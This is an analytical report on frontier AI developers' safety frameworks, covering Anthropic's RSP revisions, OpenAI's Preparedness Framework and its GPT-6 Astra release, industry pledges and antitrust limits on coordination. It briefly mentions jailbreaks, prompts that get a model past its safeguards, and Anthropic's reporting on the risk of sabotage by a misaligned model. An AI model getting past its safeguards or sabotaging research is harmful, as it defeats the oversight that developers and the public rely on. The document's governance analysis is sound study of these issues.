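| Automated research | Ambitious security research, records of all critical AI development, alignment tests, and outside review of the findings | A strong argument that neither state-backed users nor company insiders will become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, and that the models are unlikely to cause one themselves |

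Most entries in the middle column are activities. Anthropic can publish a Risk Report on time and finish its security research even if the risk remains high. The right-hand column lists results, which a bystander would much prefer. For the first three capabilities, Anthropic expects to meet or partly meet the recommendations but doesn't guarantee it. For automated research, it says only that it broadly expects to lead the industry.

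Anthropic has extra rules for relying on marginal risk. If it finds that the industry is imposing a high level of risk, and goes ahead partly because other companies' models pose that risk anyway, it must say so in a Risk Report. It must also explain in the report how its rivals' models and safeguards compare with its own, how this affected the decision, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic doesn't promise here to stay more protective than its rivals. It could publish a report concluding that the risk is unacceptably high, explain why it is proceeding, and still comply with its policy.

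### Appendix A and its gap

Anthropic's commitments about competitors are in Appendix A of the policy, which describes three scenarios.

In one scenario, Anthropic has or is about to have a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. Anthropic will then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will delay development and deployment as needed until it has that argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead.

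In another scenario, Anthropic has strong evidence that *all* competitors that have such models, or are close to having them, can make strong arguments that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic will then match or exceed their overall protection, as far as it can assess that protection, and will delay until it can do so.

The remaining scenario is milder and also covers less capable models. If a competitor introduces a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make "a significant effort" to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

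The threshold for "highly capable" is very high. In version 3.4, a model meets it if Anthropic's models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed for reasons that plausibly include automated research. A model that greatly helped people build novel weapons but did not meet this threshold would not trigger either promise of delay.

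Those two promises also leave a gap. Suppose Anthropic and two rivals are all about to finish highly capable models, and one of the rivals has poor safeguards. Appendix A contains no promise to delay in this case, because Anthropic has no clear lead and not all of its competitors are careful. Yet this is the situation people usually mean by a race. After readers asked for clarification, Anthropic added in April 2026 that it remains free to pause in any circumstances, as every company is. It now also says, perhaps sincerely, that it would "strongly consider" a pause even outside the listed scenarios, but it does not promise one.

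OpenAI and Anthropic also treat uncertainty about their rivals in opposite ways. OpenAI keeps its safeguards until it has confirmed that a rival is careless. Anthropic's duties to delay begin only when it has clear or strong evidence that its rivals are far behind or careful. If nobody knows how a rival protects its model, OpenAI must still keep its safeguards, but Anthropic has no duty to delay. As Williams and Freund put it, Anthropic used to start from a high level of protection that careless rivals could lower, and now starts from a lower level that careful rivals or a clear lead can raise.

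It is harder to establish how common such conditions are elsewhere. The Future of Life Institute found that Google DeepMind and Meta have also retreated from pledges to pause, but that doesn't mean either has a clause like section 4.3. Williams and Freund encourage other companies to copy Anthropic's promise to match better safeguards.

### When a conditional promise works

Two developers, A and B, are each about to finish a dangerous model. Each can wait until its safeguards are ready or race to release. The figures below are invented. A higher payoff is better for the company, and a higher risk is worse for the public.

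| | B waits | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | A gets 8, B gets 8; public risk 1 | A gets 1, B gets 6; public risk 6 |
| **A races** | A gets 6, B gets 1; public risk 6 | A gets 3, B gets 3; public risk 10 |

If A expects B to wait, A does better by waiting too (a payoff of 8 rather than 6), perhaps because a disaster would damage the whole industry. If A expects B to race, A does better by racing (3 rather than 1). The same is true for B. If B makes a conditional promise to wait if A does, and A believes it, neither has a reason to race.

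Suppose A thinks B will wait with probability *p*. For A, waiting is then worth 8*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 7*p*, and racing is worth 6*p* + 3(1 − *p*), or 3 + 3*p*. Waiting is better whenever *p* is above one half, so A doesn't need to be certain that B will wait. B's framework is useful to A if it raises *p* above one half. It is harder to be confident that everyone will wait when there are more companies. If A has four rivals and each is 80% likely to wait, independently of the others, the chance that all four wait is only about 41%.

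If the payoff for racing alone rises from 6 to 10, racing is better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B, although both would prefer 8 each to 3 each. This is the prisoner's dilemma. B can still promise to wait if A waits, but that promise no longer gives A enough reason to wait, because A gains most by racing while B waits.

The promise can still work if B can find out that A is racing and respond. Suppose the payoffs are yearly and the contest lasts three years. A earns 24 by waiting throughout. If A races and B notices after a year and races too, A earns 10 + 3 + 3, or 16. If B takes two years to notice, A earns 23, slightly less than by waiting. If B never notices, A earns 30. Conditional promises therefore need fairly quick detection. They also need a lead that the other company can still close, because B's response can't deter A if one year of racing wins the market for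 good.

What each company does before it has any evidence also matters. Two developers with a rule like OpenAI's both start by waiting, and keep waiting until one confirms that the other has raced. Two developers that each promise to wait only after seeing strong evidence of the other's caution could both race while looking for it. Anthropic's answer is that it intends to demonstrate its own safety in ways others can check. If its rivals do the same, the evidence will exist, but one developer has to go first without a promise in return.

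If B races whatever A does, no conditional promise will make B more careful. In the table, the public is still better off if A waits, because the public risk falls from 10 to 6. Someone with a duty to the public would therefore wait, even though A loses two points by doing so.

Anthropic in effect disputes the 6, the public risk when only B races. It argues that if a careful developer stops while others carry on without strong safeguards, the least careful will set the pace and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research, which could make the world less safe. If the risk with only B racing is 11, A protects the public by racing. Nobody has measured either number. A profits from racing in both versions of the table, so outsiders have reason to be wary of A's own estimate of the risk.

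Safeguards burden the developers that adopt them. The Next Web puts the computing overhead of the monitoring that OpenAI introduced in 2026 at about 20%. Developers sometimes accept such burdens alone. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of a company post, OpenAI said it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, despite the competitive disadvantage. It also argued that a laboratory that holds back alone can lose ground, and proposed shared rules. The pause shows that a developer can stop without first getting its rivals to agree, but it is weak evidence of whether one would stop for a year or more, which the hardest safeguards might require.

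### The dispute over RSP version 3

Anthropic gave several reasons for the rewrite. Its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial that Anthropic supported also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models tend to be available by the time such studies finish. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but evidence this uncertain was unlikely to do so.

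Governments had also come to put more weight on competitiveness and growth. Some of the safeguards Anthropic expected to need later looked impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic cites the research organisation RAND, which says that stopping the most capable state attackers from stealing a model is not currently possible and will probably require help from the national security community. Anthropic could have defined its future safeguards so that they were easy to meet, but thought this would undermine the spirit of the policy.

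Williams and Freund also argue that a company has a reason not to declare that a model has reached a threshold if doing so would require a very expensive safeguard or even a pause. A promise that looks strict can therefore make the company less honest in its risk assessments. They consider three courses Anthropic could have taken: pausing, which would mean falling behind; keeping the pledge and using the exception, which would tempt it to argue that its models added little risk; or dropping the pledge openly. They prefer the last. They first reacted negatively to the rewrite but became more positive, mainly because of the Risk Reports and the published safety goals. They also note that Anthropic did not lower its existing safeguards.

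They still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. A company that breaks a pledge to pause invites public scrutiny and perhaps regulation, but it will attract much less of either if it can instead publish a report admitting that the risk is high and justifying the release. They also worry that other companies will weaken their own pledges without publishing more in return. This worry is reasonable because developers do copy one another. OpenAI, for instance, acknowledges that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's.

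Critics object that Anthropic withdrew an unconditional promise. Its defenders reply that the footnote made the promise conditional from the start. Williams and Freund accept this reply but say that Anthropic gave the impression of a binding pledge and failed to correct it. On the wording alone, both sides have a case, because the policy's headline stated the promise without the condition in the footnote.

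The critics have a stronger argument about how Anthropic ended the pledge. Anthropic used its general power to amend the policy, without claiming that any rival had triggered the exception in the footnote, which readers could have known about. It wrote in version 3.0 that the situation it feared, in which careful developers pause while careless ones move ahead, "has not yet arisen". It therefore replaced the pledge in advance, using a power that would have been enough to end even a pledge with no exceptions.

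The timing also attracts suspicion, because a promise matters most just before it becomes hard to keep, and that is when Anthropic changed this one. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic said that its latest model did not cross a threshold for automating AI research, but that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. Crossing the threshold would have obliged Anthropic to explain how it had reduced the risks of misaligned models to acceptable levels. Version 3.0 dropped both the threshold and the obligation. This doesn't prove that Anthropic was avoiding a duty it was about to incur. Also on 10 February, it published a report on the risk of sabotage by that model, although it had concluded that the policy did not require one.

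Competition also cannot explain everything Anthropic left out. Williams and Freund suggest it could have promised a minimum level of staffing or investment for its safety goals, or required the board to approve the deployment of models above a certain capability. These promises would be a relatively small burden, and Anthropic could keep them however its rivals behaved.

### Whether a rival can demand anything

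OpenAI wants "the public, governments, and our industry peers" to be able to trust that it follows the Preparedness Framework, but the framework's marginal-risk clause gives those peers no rights. If OpenAI judged that a company had poor safeguards, that company could not insist on seeing the evidence or correcting it. A careful company also could not stop OpenAI from lowering its own safeguards in response to another developer's carelessness.

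Competitors have more to gain from Appendix A. If every competitor near the frontier can show that its models are safe, Anthropic promises to match them. This benefits the public, and it also benefits those competitors because Anthropic will not undercut them by releasing sooner with less protection. But Anthropic decides whether the evidence is strong enough and whether it has matched them, and it offers competitors no procedure for disputing its decisions.

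Ben's promise to look after Ana's mother while Ana is abroad illustrates the difference. Suppose he had promised Ana to visit only for as long as her brother visited too. If the brother stops, Ben may stop, and the mother loses both visitors. The brother can change what Ben owes by ending his own visits, but while those visits continue, only Ana can demand that Ben visit or excuse him from doing so. Rival developers are in the brother's position and the public is in the mother's, but neither company identifies anyone in Ana's position, who could demand that the company keep its promise or excuse it.

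Rivals have some practical influence over what each company must do. A developer that releases a dangerous model without safeguards may free OpenAI to weaken its own safeguards, and one that proves its models safe helps create the conditions under which Anthropic must delay. A bystander's conduct does not affect either company's obligations under these clauses, although the bystander bears the risk if the safeguards are weakened.

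## What developers have promised one another

A rival cannot enforce OpenAI's or Anthropic's framework, but developers have made joint promises outside those documents. Six of them share information about dangerous flaws through an industry body. In September 2026 the heads of several leading companies called for slower development, and six companies signed a joint commitment at the White House. Any of these amounts to a duty between developers only if one company can insist that another keep its word.

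### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry non-profit that launched in July 2023. Its *Membership* page names six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. To join, a company must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale and has a proven commitment to safety. According to the Forum's *Our mission*, members' fees fund the organisation and members' representatives make up the board that oversees it. If the board had to decide whether a member had broken a promise, the people deciding would come from the accused company and its competitors.

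In March 2025 all the members signed an agreement on sharing information. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* sets out what it covers:

- weaknesses in a model's safety or security, such as a "jailbreak", a prompt that gets a model past its own safeguards;
- threats from people who try to break into models or manipulate them;
- worrying capabilities, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or the ability to act autonomously.

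The Frontier Model Forum calls its information-sharing agreement voluntary, and members do not appear to owe one another any information under it. *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, the Forum's February 2026 progress update, says the agreement "enables" companies to share and gives examples of what "may be shared". If Google found a jailbreak that also worked on ChatGPT and did not tell OpenAI, OpenAI would have no obvious ground for complaint.

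A member that receives information has a stricter obligation. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) explains that the member may use what it learns only for listed purposes, all related to safety or security. Suppose Google does warn OpenAI about the jailbreak. OpenAI may use the warning to repair ChatGPT or design better tests, but not to advertise ChatGPT as harder to jailbreak than Google's model. This restriction is the closest thing to a real duty that one developer owes another, and it would protect Google's commercial interests as well as anyone's safety.

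It is unclear what Google could do if OpenAI broke this rule. In its public accounts, the Forum refers to legal protections and safeguarding intellectual property but mentions no fine, expulsion or complaints procedure. The full agreement is not public, as a commenter pointed out in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, so outsiders can't check whether it contains penalties. If it is an ordinary contract, Google could presumably sue, unless the terms rule that out.

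The Forum reasonably argues that disclosure should stay voluntary because a company will share less about its failed safeguards if it expects a regulator's penalty, a lawsuit or a competitive disadvantage to follow. The Forum therefore separates sharing from incident reporting, in which a company notifies a public authority, usually because the law requires it. It also advises against information-sharing schemes that would accidentally trigger a duty to report.

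A voluntary information-sharing scheme is weakest when a company has the most to lose by sharing, such as when it finds a dangerous flaw in its own model a week before launch. The Frontier Model Forum says the first year of sharing led to concrete safety improvements at its members, which is encouraging, although those members run the Forum.

The companies have also used the Forum to protect their products. *AI Geopolitical Risk Just Got Real*, a commentary relaying Bloomberg's reporting, says that in April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began sharing detection methods to stop Chinese "adversarial distillation", in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a rival's. Distillation can be a safety problem because the copy may lack the original's safeguards, but the companies would have a strong commercial reason to stop it even if the copies were safe.

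The Frontier Model Forum would be a natural place for developers to agree on common limits. Its *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks* compares two ways of judging a model's risk but doesn't choose one for Forum members. A fixed historical standard may hold a developer back while less careful companies carry on, whereas judging only marginal risk may lead to "risk creep", a gradual rise in the risk that everyone accepts. The paper says harmonised practices might help.

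Some developers have gone beyond sharing information and tested each other's models. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's publicly available models, and both published their findings that August. Neither announced a commitment to repeat the tests. In September 2026, Elon Musk, who heads xAI, proposed that competing laboratories test one another's models before release, according to the law firm Fladgate's newsletter, *AI Round-Up* (2026). Such an arrangement could create a continuing obligation, but so far it is only a proposal.

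### The Joint Commitment

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities after a meeting with President Trump. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* lists them as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Nvidia and xAI are not members of the Frontier Model Forum, while Amazon and Microsoft are members but did not sign.

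The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, goes through the four commitments. Each company will:

1. adopt "robust internal controls" to monitor the capabilities and behaviour of its models;
2. empower an internal team to put those controls into practice;
3. have an external auditor evaluate the controls and the team's work;
4. appoint an independent committee of its board to oversee the team and review the auditor's reports.

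Each company can do all of this alone, even though the commitment's title includes the word "joint". Google sets up its own controls, hires its own auditor and reports to its own board. The commitment is not even competitor-dependent, because Google's obligations would stay the same if Meta never hired an auditor. Neither Duball nor the Cato Institute describes any way for Google to object if that happened.

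The companies' promise is more naturally described as one made to the government, because they agreed to it with the president at the White House. But the White House announced no way of enforcing it. Trump called it "morally binding", which leaves open whom a company would wrong by breaking it. Ben's promise morally binds him to Ana, but a man who vows to give up smoking may feel just as bound without owing it to anybody.

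The public is the most plausible beneficiary. The Cato Institute expects the audits to assure people that developers are working to a high standard. It also says the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, might be able to punish a company that breaks the promise, because the promise is public. Citizens and other signatories could not use that power themselves.

The think tank broadly welcomes the commitment but asks who will decide whether a company's controls are "robust", whether a good audit will protect a company from legal action, and what happens if a new developer refuses to join. It likes that companies choose their own auditors, because a government licensing scheme could be slow and rigid. However, an auditor has a reason to be lenient with a client that can replace it.

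A company could also carry out all four commitments while developing its models as fast as it could. Duball quotes Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center as saying that the risks would fall only with robust legal liability, regulation and a change in the "race dynamics" among developers. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the agreement a start.

### Pledges to slow down and admit evaluators

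Two weeks earlier, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had addressed the race in an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". According to Fladgate's summary, he wanted outside evaluators to have permanent access to AI companies so they could verify safety measures. He also wanted the leading developers to coordinate on common safety standards, and democratic and authoritarian governments to coordinate with each other.

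*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed variations of the proposal within hours. Zuckerberg disagreed, arguing that developers already have strong incentives to move at a safe pace.

A company can admit evaluators on its own, and this part of the proposal produced the clearest pledge. Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks* reports that Altman said OpenAI would follow Anthropic's lead and bring in independent evaluators. Anthropic had hoped for this kind of imitation when it spoke of a "race to the top", but Altman's statement did not give Anthropic a claim against OpenAI. Similarly, a shop that matches a competitor's refund policy owes refunds to its own customers, and the competitor has no claim if the shop stops paying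 them.

Embedded evaluators could still be useful to competitors. Conditional promises to wait depend on quickly detecting a developer that is racing, and an evaluator with permanent access to OpenAI would be well placed to notice if it was. Anthropic would benefit only if it could trust the evaluators and learned what they had found. At the end of September, International Business Times UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic Want Outside AI Safety Checks* (2026) still raised the question of who would choose the evaluators.

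The pledge to slow down is much vaguer. Amodei asked the industry to improve its models' capabilities more slowly, and a chief executive can endorse that without accepting any particular rate, limit or date. A company that had planned six major releases in a year could claim to have slowed down if it made five, or even if it made all six, by saying it would otherwise have made seven.

### What developers have done since

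By the end of September, OpenAI had cancelled the release of its latest model over safety concerns, Fladgate reports. That sacrifice is some evidence that the talk of caution was sincere. But OpenAI was responding to problems with its own model, so the decision is weak evidence of whether it would slow down to keep a promise to a rival.

OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a more ambitious project, a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The idea came from Hassabis, who in July had called for an American organisation, funded mostly by industry, to test the most powerful systems before their release. The companies' model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves.

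Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, relays further details from news reports that she had not independently verified. The companies tentatively call the new body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hope to launch it by early 2027. It would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors. The companies originally wanted federal oversight, but that plan stalled when a draft executive order didn't win enough support within the Trump administration.

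Such a body could create duties between developers. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to submit their models for testing and to accept an order not to release one, each would have a reason to insist that the others obey. FINRA, which is supervised by a federal agency, can fine a broker or bar it from the business. The three AI companies are going ahead without government oversight, and as of late September nobody had explained what powers the new body would have over them.

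Lawmakers may require embedded evaluators before developers agree to admit them. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in November California unveiled proposals that include independent monitors in AI laboratories. If the proposals became law, developers in the state would have to admit monitors whether or not their rivals did.

The companies have also endorsed the less demanding Dumfries House Principles, which Nvidia, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic helped to develop. The principles grew out of a meeting King Charles hosted in Scotland in September, and he launched them on 4 December. According to Khaleej Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026), the ten principles include the view that prudence at the frontier is common sense. IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026) explains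 that they are meant to help people judge their choices and do not prescribe a system of regulation. A developer would struggle to use them to show that another had broken a promise.

### What antitrust law allows

American developers have a legal reason to avoid binding one another too tightly. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. OpenAI may delay a product on its own for almost any reason. But if OpenAI and Google agree to delay their products, customers have fewer choices, and courts usually condemn agreements between competitors to restrict output without considering the companies' motives.

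Courts examine the effects of some other agreements more closely, but an appeal to safety may still fail. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to bid against one another on price. The society argued that cheap bids would lead to dangerous structures. The Court held that an industry could not defend a restraint by arguing that competition itself was harmful.

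Developers have more freedom to exchange information about dangers. The Frontier Model Forum says it designed its sharing arrangements to comply with antitrust law. Several experts cited in The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* pointed to an earlier statement by US antitrust authorities that companies may share cybersecurity information. Miller, an antitrust lawyer, thinks developers have more room for joint safety work than the recent debate suggests, through several existing avenues that offer different degrees of protection and oversight.

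Amodei nevertheless asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Chris Lehane, OpenAI's top lobbyist, said that the companies did not need one to talk about safety. Both may be right, because they were describing different conversations. Engineers who exchange jailbreaks face little risk under the Sherman Act. According to Miller, Amodei wanted competitors to be able to discuss joint limits on the pace of development, which comes much closer to an agreement to restrict output.

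The request seems to have grown since then. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The administration was skeptical, as the headline suggests. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* describes similar doubts among lawmakers and smaller technology companies.

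FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson gave the main reason for suspicion when he noted that companies were asking both for regulation, which can keep new competitors out, and for an exemption from the antitrust law that makes existing competitors compete. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian company Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse and proposes a different structure for safety talks.

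These critics have a good point about who writes the rules. Three large companies could easily choose testing standards they can afford and Cohere can't. But a slowdown that bound only those three would be a poor way to keep Cohere out, because it would give Cohere time to catch up. It could still harm customers, who would wait longer for better products, and it could save the three companies a great deal of money. An exemption that let them agree on a pause, but not on prices or on standards for outsiders, would answer some of the criticism if a public authority could check what they discussed.

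*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes a case in which four consumers allege that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Musk's xAI) agreed to slow AI development. They base their complaint on public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordination on pace would need a waiver and Altman's that OpenAI would not wait for one. To win, they must show that the companies reached an agreement, since competitors can legally make the same decision separately.

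As in this lawsuit, users can sue developers for promising one another to slow down, even though they cannot demand that any developer keep that promise. The lawsuit also gives the companies a strong incentive to describe whatever they do as their own independent choice.

### Mutual duties or parallel promises

| Arrangement | Whom does it bind? | Who benefits? | Who can demand performance? | Who can alter or waive it? |
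|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum's information-sharing agreement | Its six members | Users and bystanders, through better safeguards; members, through limits on how others use their information | Nobody can demand sharing; a member may be able to object to misuse of what it shared | Presumably the members together |
| Joint Commitment | Its six signatories | Mainly the public | Nobody under the commitment itself; perhaps the FTC | Apparently each signatory for itself |
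| Pledges to admit evaluators | Anthropic and OpenAI | The public; rivals, if they learn the findings | Nobody | Each company for itself |
| Endorsements of a slower pace | At most, the companies whose leaders gave them | The public, if the slowdown is real; the companies, if it saves them money | Nobody | Each company for itself |

The evidence suggests that developers have mostly made parallel promises, in which several companies say they will do similar things and each remains free to stop without asking the others. The limits on using shared information are the one probable exception, but they govern what a company does with a warning from a rival, not whether it releases a dangerous model.

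The lack of a published pact is weak evidence that developers would rather have no duties to one another, because antitrust law gives them a reason to avoid such duties, or at least to avoid writing them down. Their lobbying is better evidence of what they want. Companies that ask Congress and regulators for permission to coordinate a slowdown presumably want to be able to hold one another to it, and do not believe they safely can now.

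## Who applies, checks and changes a framework

Neither users nor rivals can make a developer follow its framework, so that job falls first to people inside the company. At OpenAI, the chief executive decides whether to release a dangerous model, and the board can reverse the decision. Anthropic has given part of the checking to a separate trust. The first real test of OpenAI's arrangements came in September 2026, when it released GPT-6 Astra, its first model at the "Critical" level. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI is supposed to halt development at that level.

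### A release decision at OpenAI

Suppose OpenAI wants to sell access to a newly finished model. Staff first run automated tests. For each test, OpenAI has chosen in advance a score that suggests the model may have reached a capability threshold. Staff send the results to the internal Safety Advisory Group in a Capabilities Report. According to OpenAI, the group considers the scores but is not bound by them. It can conclude that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for a slower study, such as a laboratory trial.

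If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report listing the ways the model could cause severe harm, the safeguards against each, how well those safeguards work and how much risk remains. The group then recommends release, asks for more testing, or finds the protection inadequate and proposes improvements. It is supposed to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

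Users take no part in either review, though OpenAI lists their reports about earlier models among the evidence it might use to show that a model is well aligned. The group may ask independent experts for an opinion.

The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, then decides whether to accept the remaining risk and release the model. The advisory group cannot block this decision, and the chief executive can make it without the group's participation. The company's leadership appoints the group's chair and appoints its members for one-year terms. Members who often advise against releases therefore need the people who wanted those releases to reappoint them. This gives members a reason to soften their advice, though it doesn't prove that they do.

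The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board can see how the process works, demand reports and review decisions, and the full board can reverse those decisions. But OpenAI can release a model without the board's prior approval, so attackers could use the model before the board reverses the decision. The public has no seat on the committee and no procedure for asking it to review a decision.

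Employees have more rights here than outsiders. They can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with some limits for sensitive information, and they can report suspected breaches of the framework. OpenAI promises to give the public its reasoning for major releases, but it does not promise to say if the chief executive overruled the group.

OpenAI has also reorganised the staff who produce the evidence. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a Financial Times report that the company disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. OpenAI denied this and said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. Nobody disputes that senior staff in existing teams now hold these responsibilities. The framework gives its formal duties to the advisory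 group and the leadership, so OpenAI could rearrange the teams without amending it.

### Anthropic and its Trust

Anthropic used to have a similar process. Under version 2.2 of the RSP, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a model had the safeguards it needed, then told the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead. In version 3.0, Anthropic introduced Risk Reports, which quantify the risk across all the models it has deployed.

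The Trust can elect a majority of Anthropic's directors, and its members have no financial stake in the company. In April 2026, version 3.2 of the RSP gave the Trust a larger role in checking the Risk Reports. The Trust can now request an external review of a report, and Anthropic needs the Trust's approval for the reviewers it selects. Anthropic must also brief the Trust regularly.

The Trust's new powers could matter if Anthropic's management was confident in a report and the trustees were not. The trustees could ask for a second opinion that management didn't want, and could reject a reviewer they thought too friendly. At OpenAI, the company decides whether a model warrants outside testing, and the advisory group decides whether to consult independent experts. However, the Trust's new powers don't oblige Anthropic to hold back a model after a bad review. Only reports that rely heavily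 on marginal risk need the Trust's approval, along with the board's.

The trustees might be described as representing the public, because their role is to weigh interests other than profit. But existing trustees, rather than the public, elect new ones, and a user who thinks a Risk Report is wrong has no right to a hearing before the trustees. Employees are better placed than users to raise concerns, as they are at OpenAI. A revised policy lets Anthropic's staff ask informally about a possible violation as well as report one, and protects them against retaliation.

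### Changing the rules

OpenAI uses the same process to change its Preparedness Framework as it does to approve a model's release. The Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation and the leadership decides, but the board can reverse the decision. The chief executive can therefore relax a rule that would block a release they want. OpenAI promises to review the framework at least once a year but sets no period for public notice or comment before changing it.

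According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI formally assesses the framework at least once a year, and those who can propose updates include the head of safety systems, the chief information security officer and the general counsel.

Anthropic keeps a better public record. It lists every version of the RSP with its effective date on one page, and provides marked-up copies of most of the recent ones. Readers need this because four versions took effect between 24 February and 26 May 2026. Some changes were minor, but others could affect which models need protection, such as the revised threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in version 3.3.

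In 2023 Anthropic promised to publish changes before acting on them, but the 2026 log entries announcing new versions carry the same dates as the versions themselves, so readers would apparently learn of a change on the day it took effect. Comments can still help afterwards. When readers found two passages of version 3.0 unclear, Anthropic clarified both within six weeks, though it didn't have to respond. One passage defined a doubling in the speed of AI progress, which could have meant that researchers had become twice as productive. Anthropic explained that it meant progress in the abilities of AI systems.

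Anthropic also disclosed in October 2024 that it had not fully followed the first RSP:

- It had finished its latest evaluations three days after the three-month deadline.
- It had replaced some tests of autonomy without updating the policy, which arguably required an update.
- It had left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting the model reason step by step.
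- In one domain, it had not designed its tests to establish the promised sixfold safety margin.

The three days hardly matter, but the missing margin is more serious. Anthropic had meant the margin to provide warning before a model became dangerous, and without it the company was relying on observation and rough predictions. Anthropic judged that all four lapses posed minimal risk. It then amended the policy, doubled the interval between evaluations to six months and concluded that it needed more flexibility.

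Anthropic deserves credit for admitting all this, whereas OpenAI promises only to investigate and correct breaches, not to publish them. But Anthropic also decided how much its own breach mattered and what the rules would be from then on. If Ben missed a visit to Ana's mother, he would have to ask Ana, rather than decide for himself that her mother had been fine and that he would visit half as often.

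### The Astra decision

When a model reaches the Critical level for cyber capability, the Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a "Critical standard". OpenAI must also have safeguards in place that sufficiently minimise the risk while development continues. Version 2 lists the security practices that OpenAI requires for "High" models, but has no such list for Critical ones. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level.

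On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the level. It gave further accounts in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* on 18 August and *Path to Astra* on 1 September. Reinforcement learning, mentioned in the table, is training by trial and reward.

| Date | What OpenAI concluded or announced | What happened to development |
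|---|---|---|
| 7 August | It cannot rule out Critical cyber capability | It pauses work on Astra that does not yet meet stricter security controls; other work continues |
| 18 August | It has slowed down and will "evolve" the framework | It has already paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks; its largest planned run is on hold; some Astra training continues |
| 28 August | The new requirements for its large training run are in place | It restarts the run |
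| 1 September | Astra is Critical, and its safeguards are sufficient for release | It still holds back some smaller experimental runs |
| 3 September | It publishes the system card | It begins the release |

OpenAI slowed but never completely halted development of Astra. Even the two-week pause is only partly relevant, because OpenAI said the pause came after the July break-in at Hugging Face and was meant to harden its training systems. The company might have paused even if Astra had been less capable.

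OpenAI can argue that it had no duty to halt on 7 August, because it had found only that Astra might be Critical. The framework's rule to halt applies when a model reaches the Critical threshold. For models that OpenAI forecasts will reach it, the framework calls for extreme caution and extra safeguards. By the time OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the threshold, it considered the safeguards good enough for release.

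On that reading, the rule to halt applied for no time, or at most for the unknown interval between OpenAI's conclusion and its announcement. A developer could keep training a model throughout an investigation, then announce the threshold and the solution together. But halting whenever a test is inconclusive would also be a problem, because the uncertainty may last for months. Anthropic had said in February that it was finding it hard to rule out one of its own thresholds. OpenAI stopped only the work it considered least secure, which was sensible but is not what the framework describes for either case.

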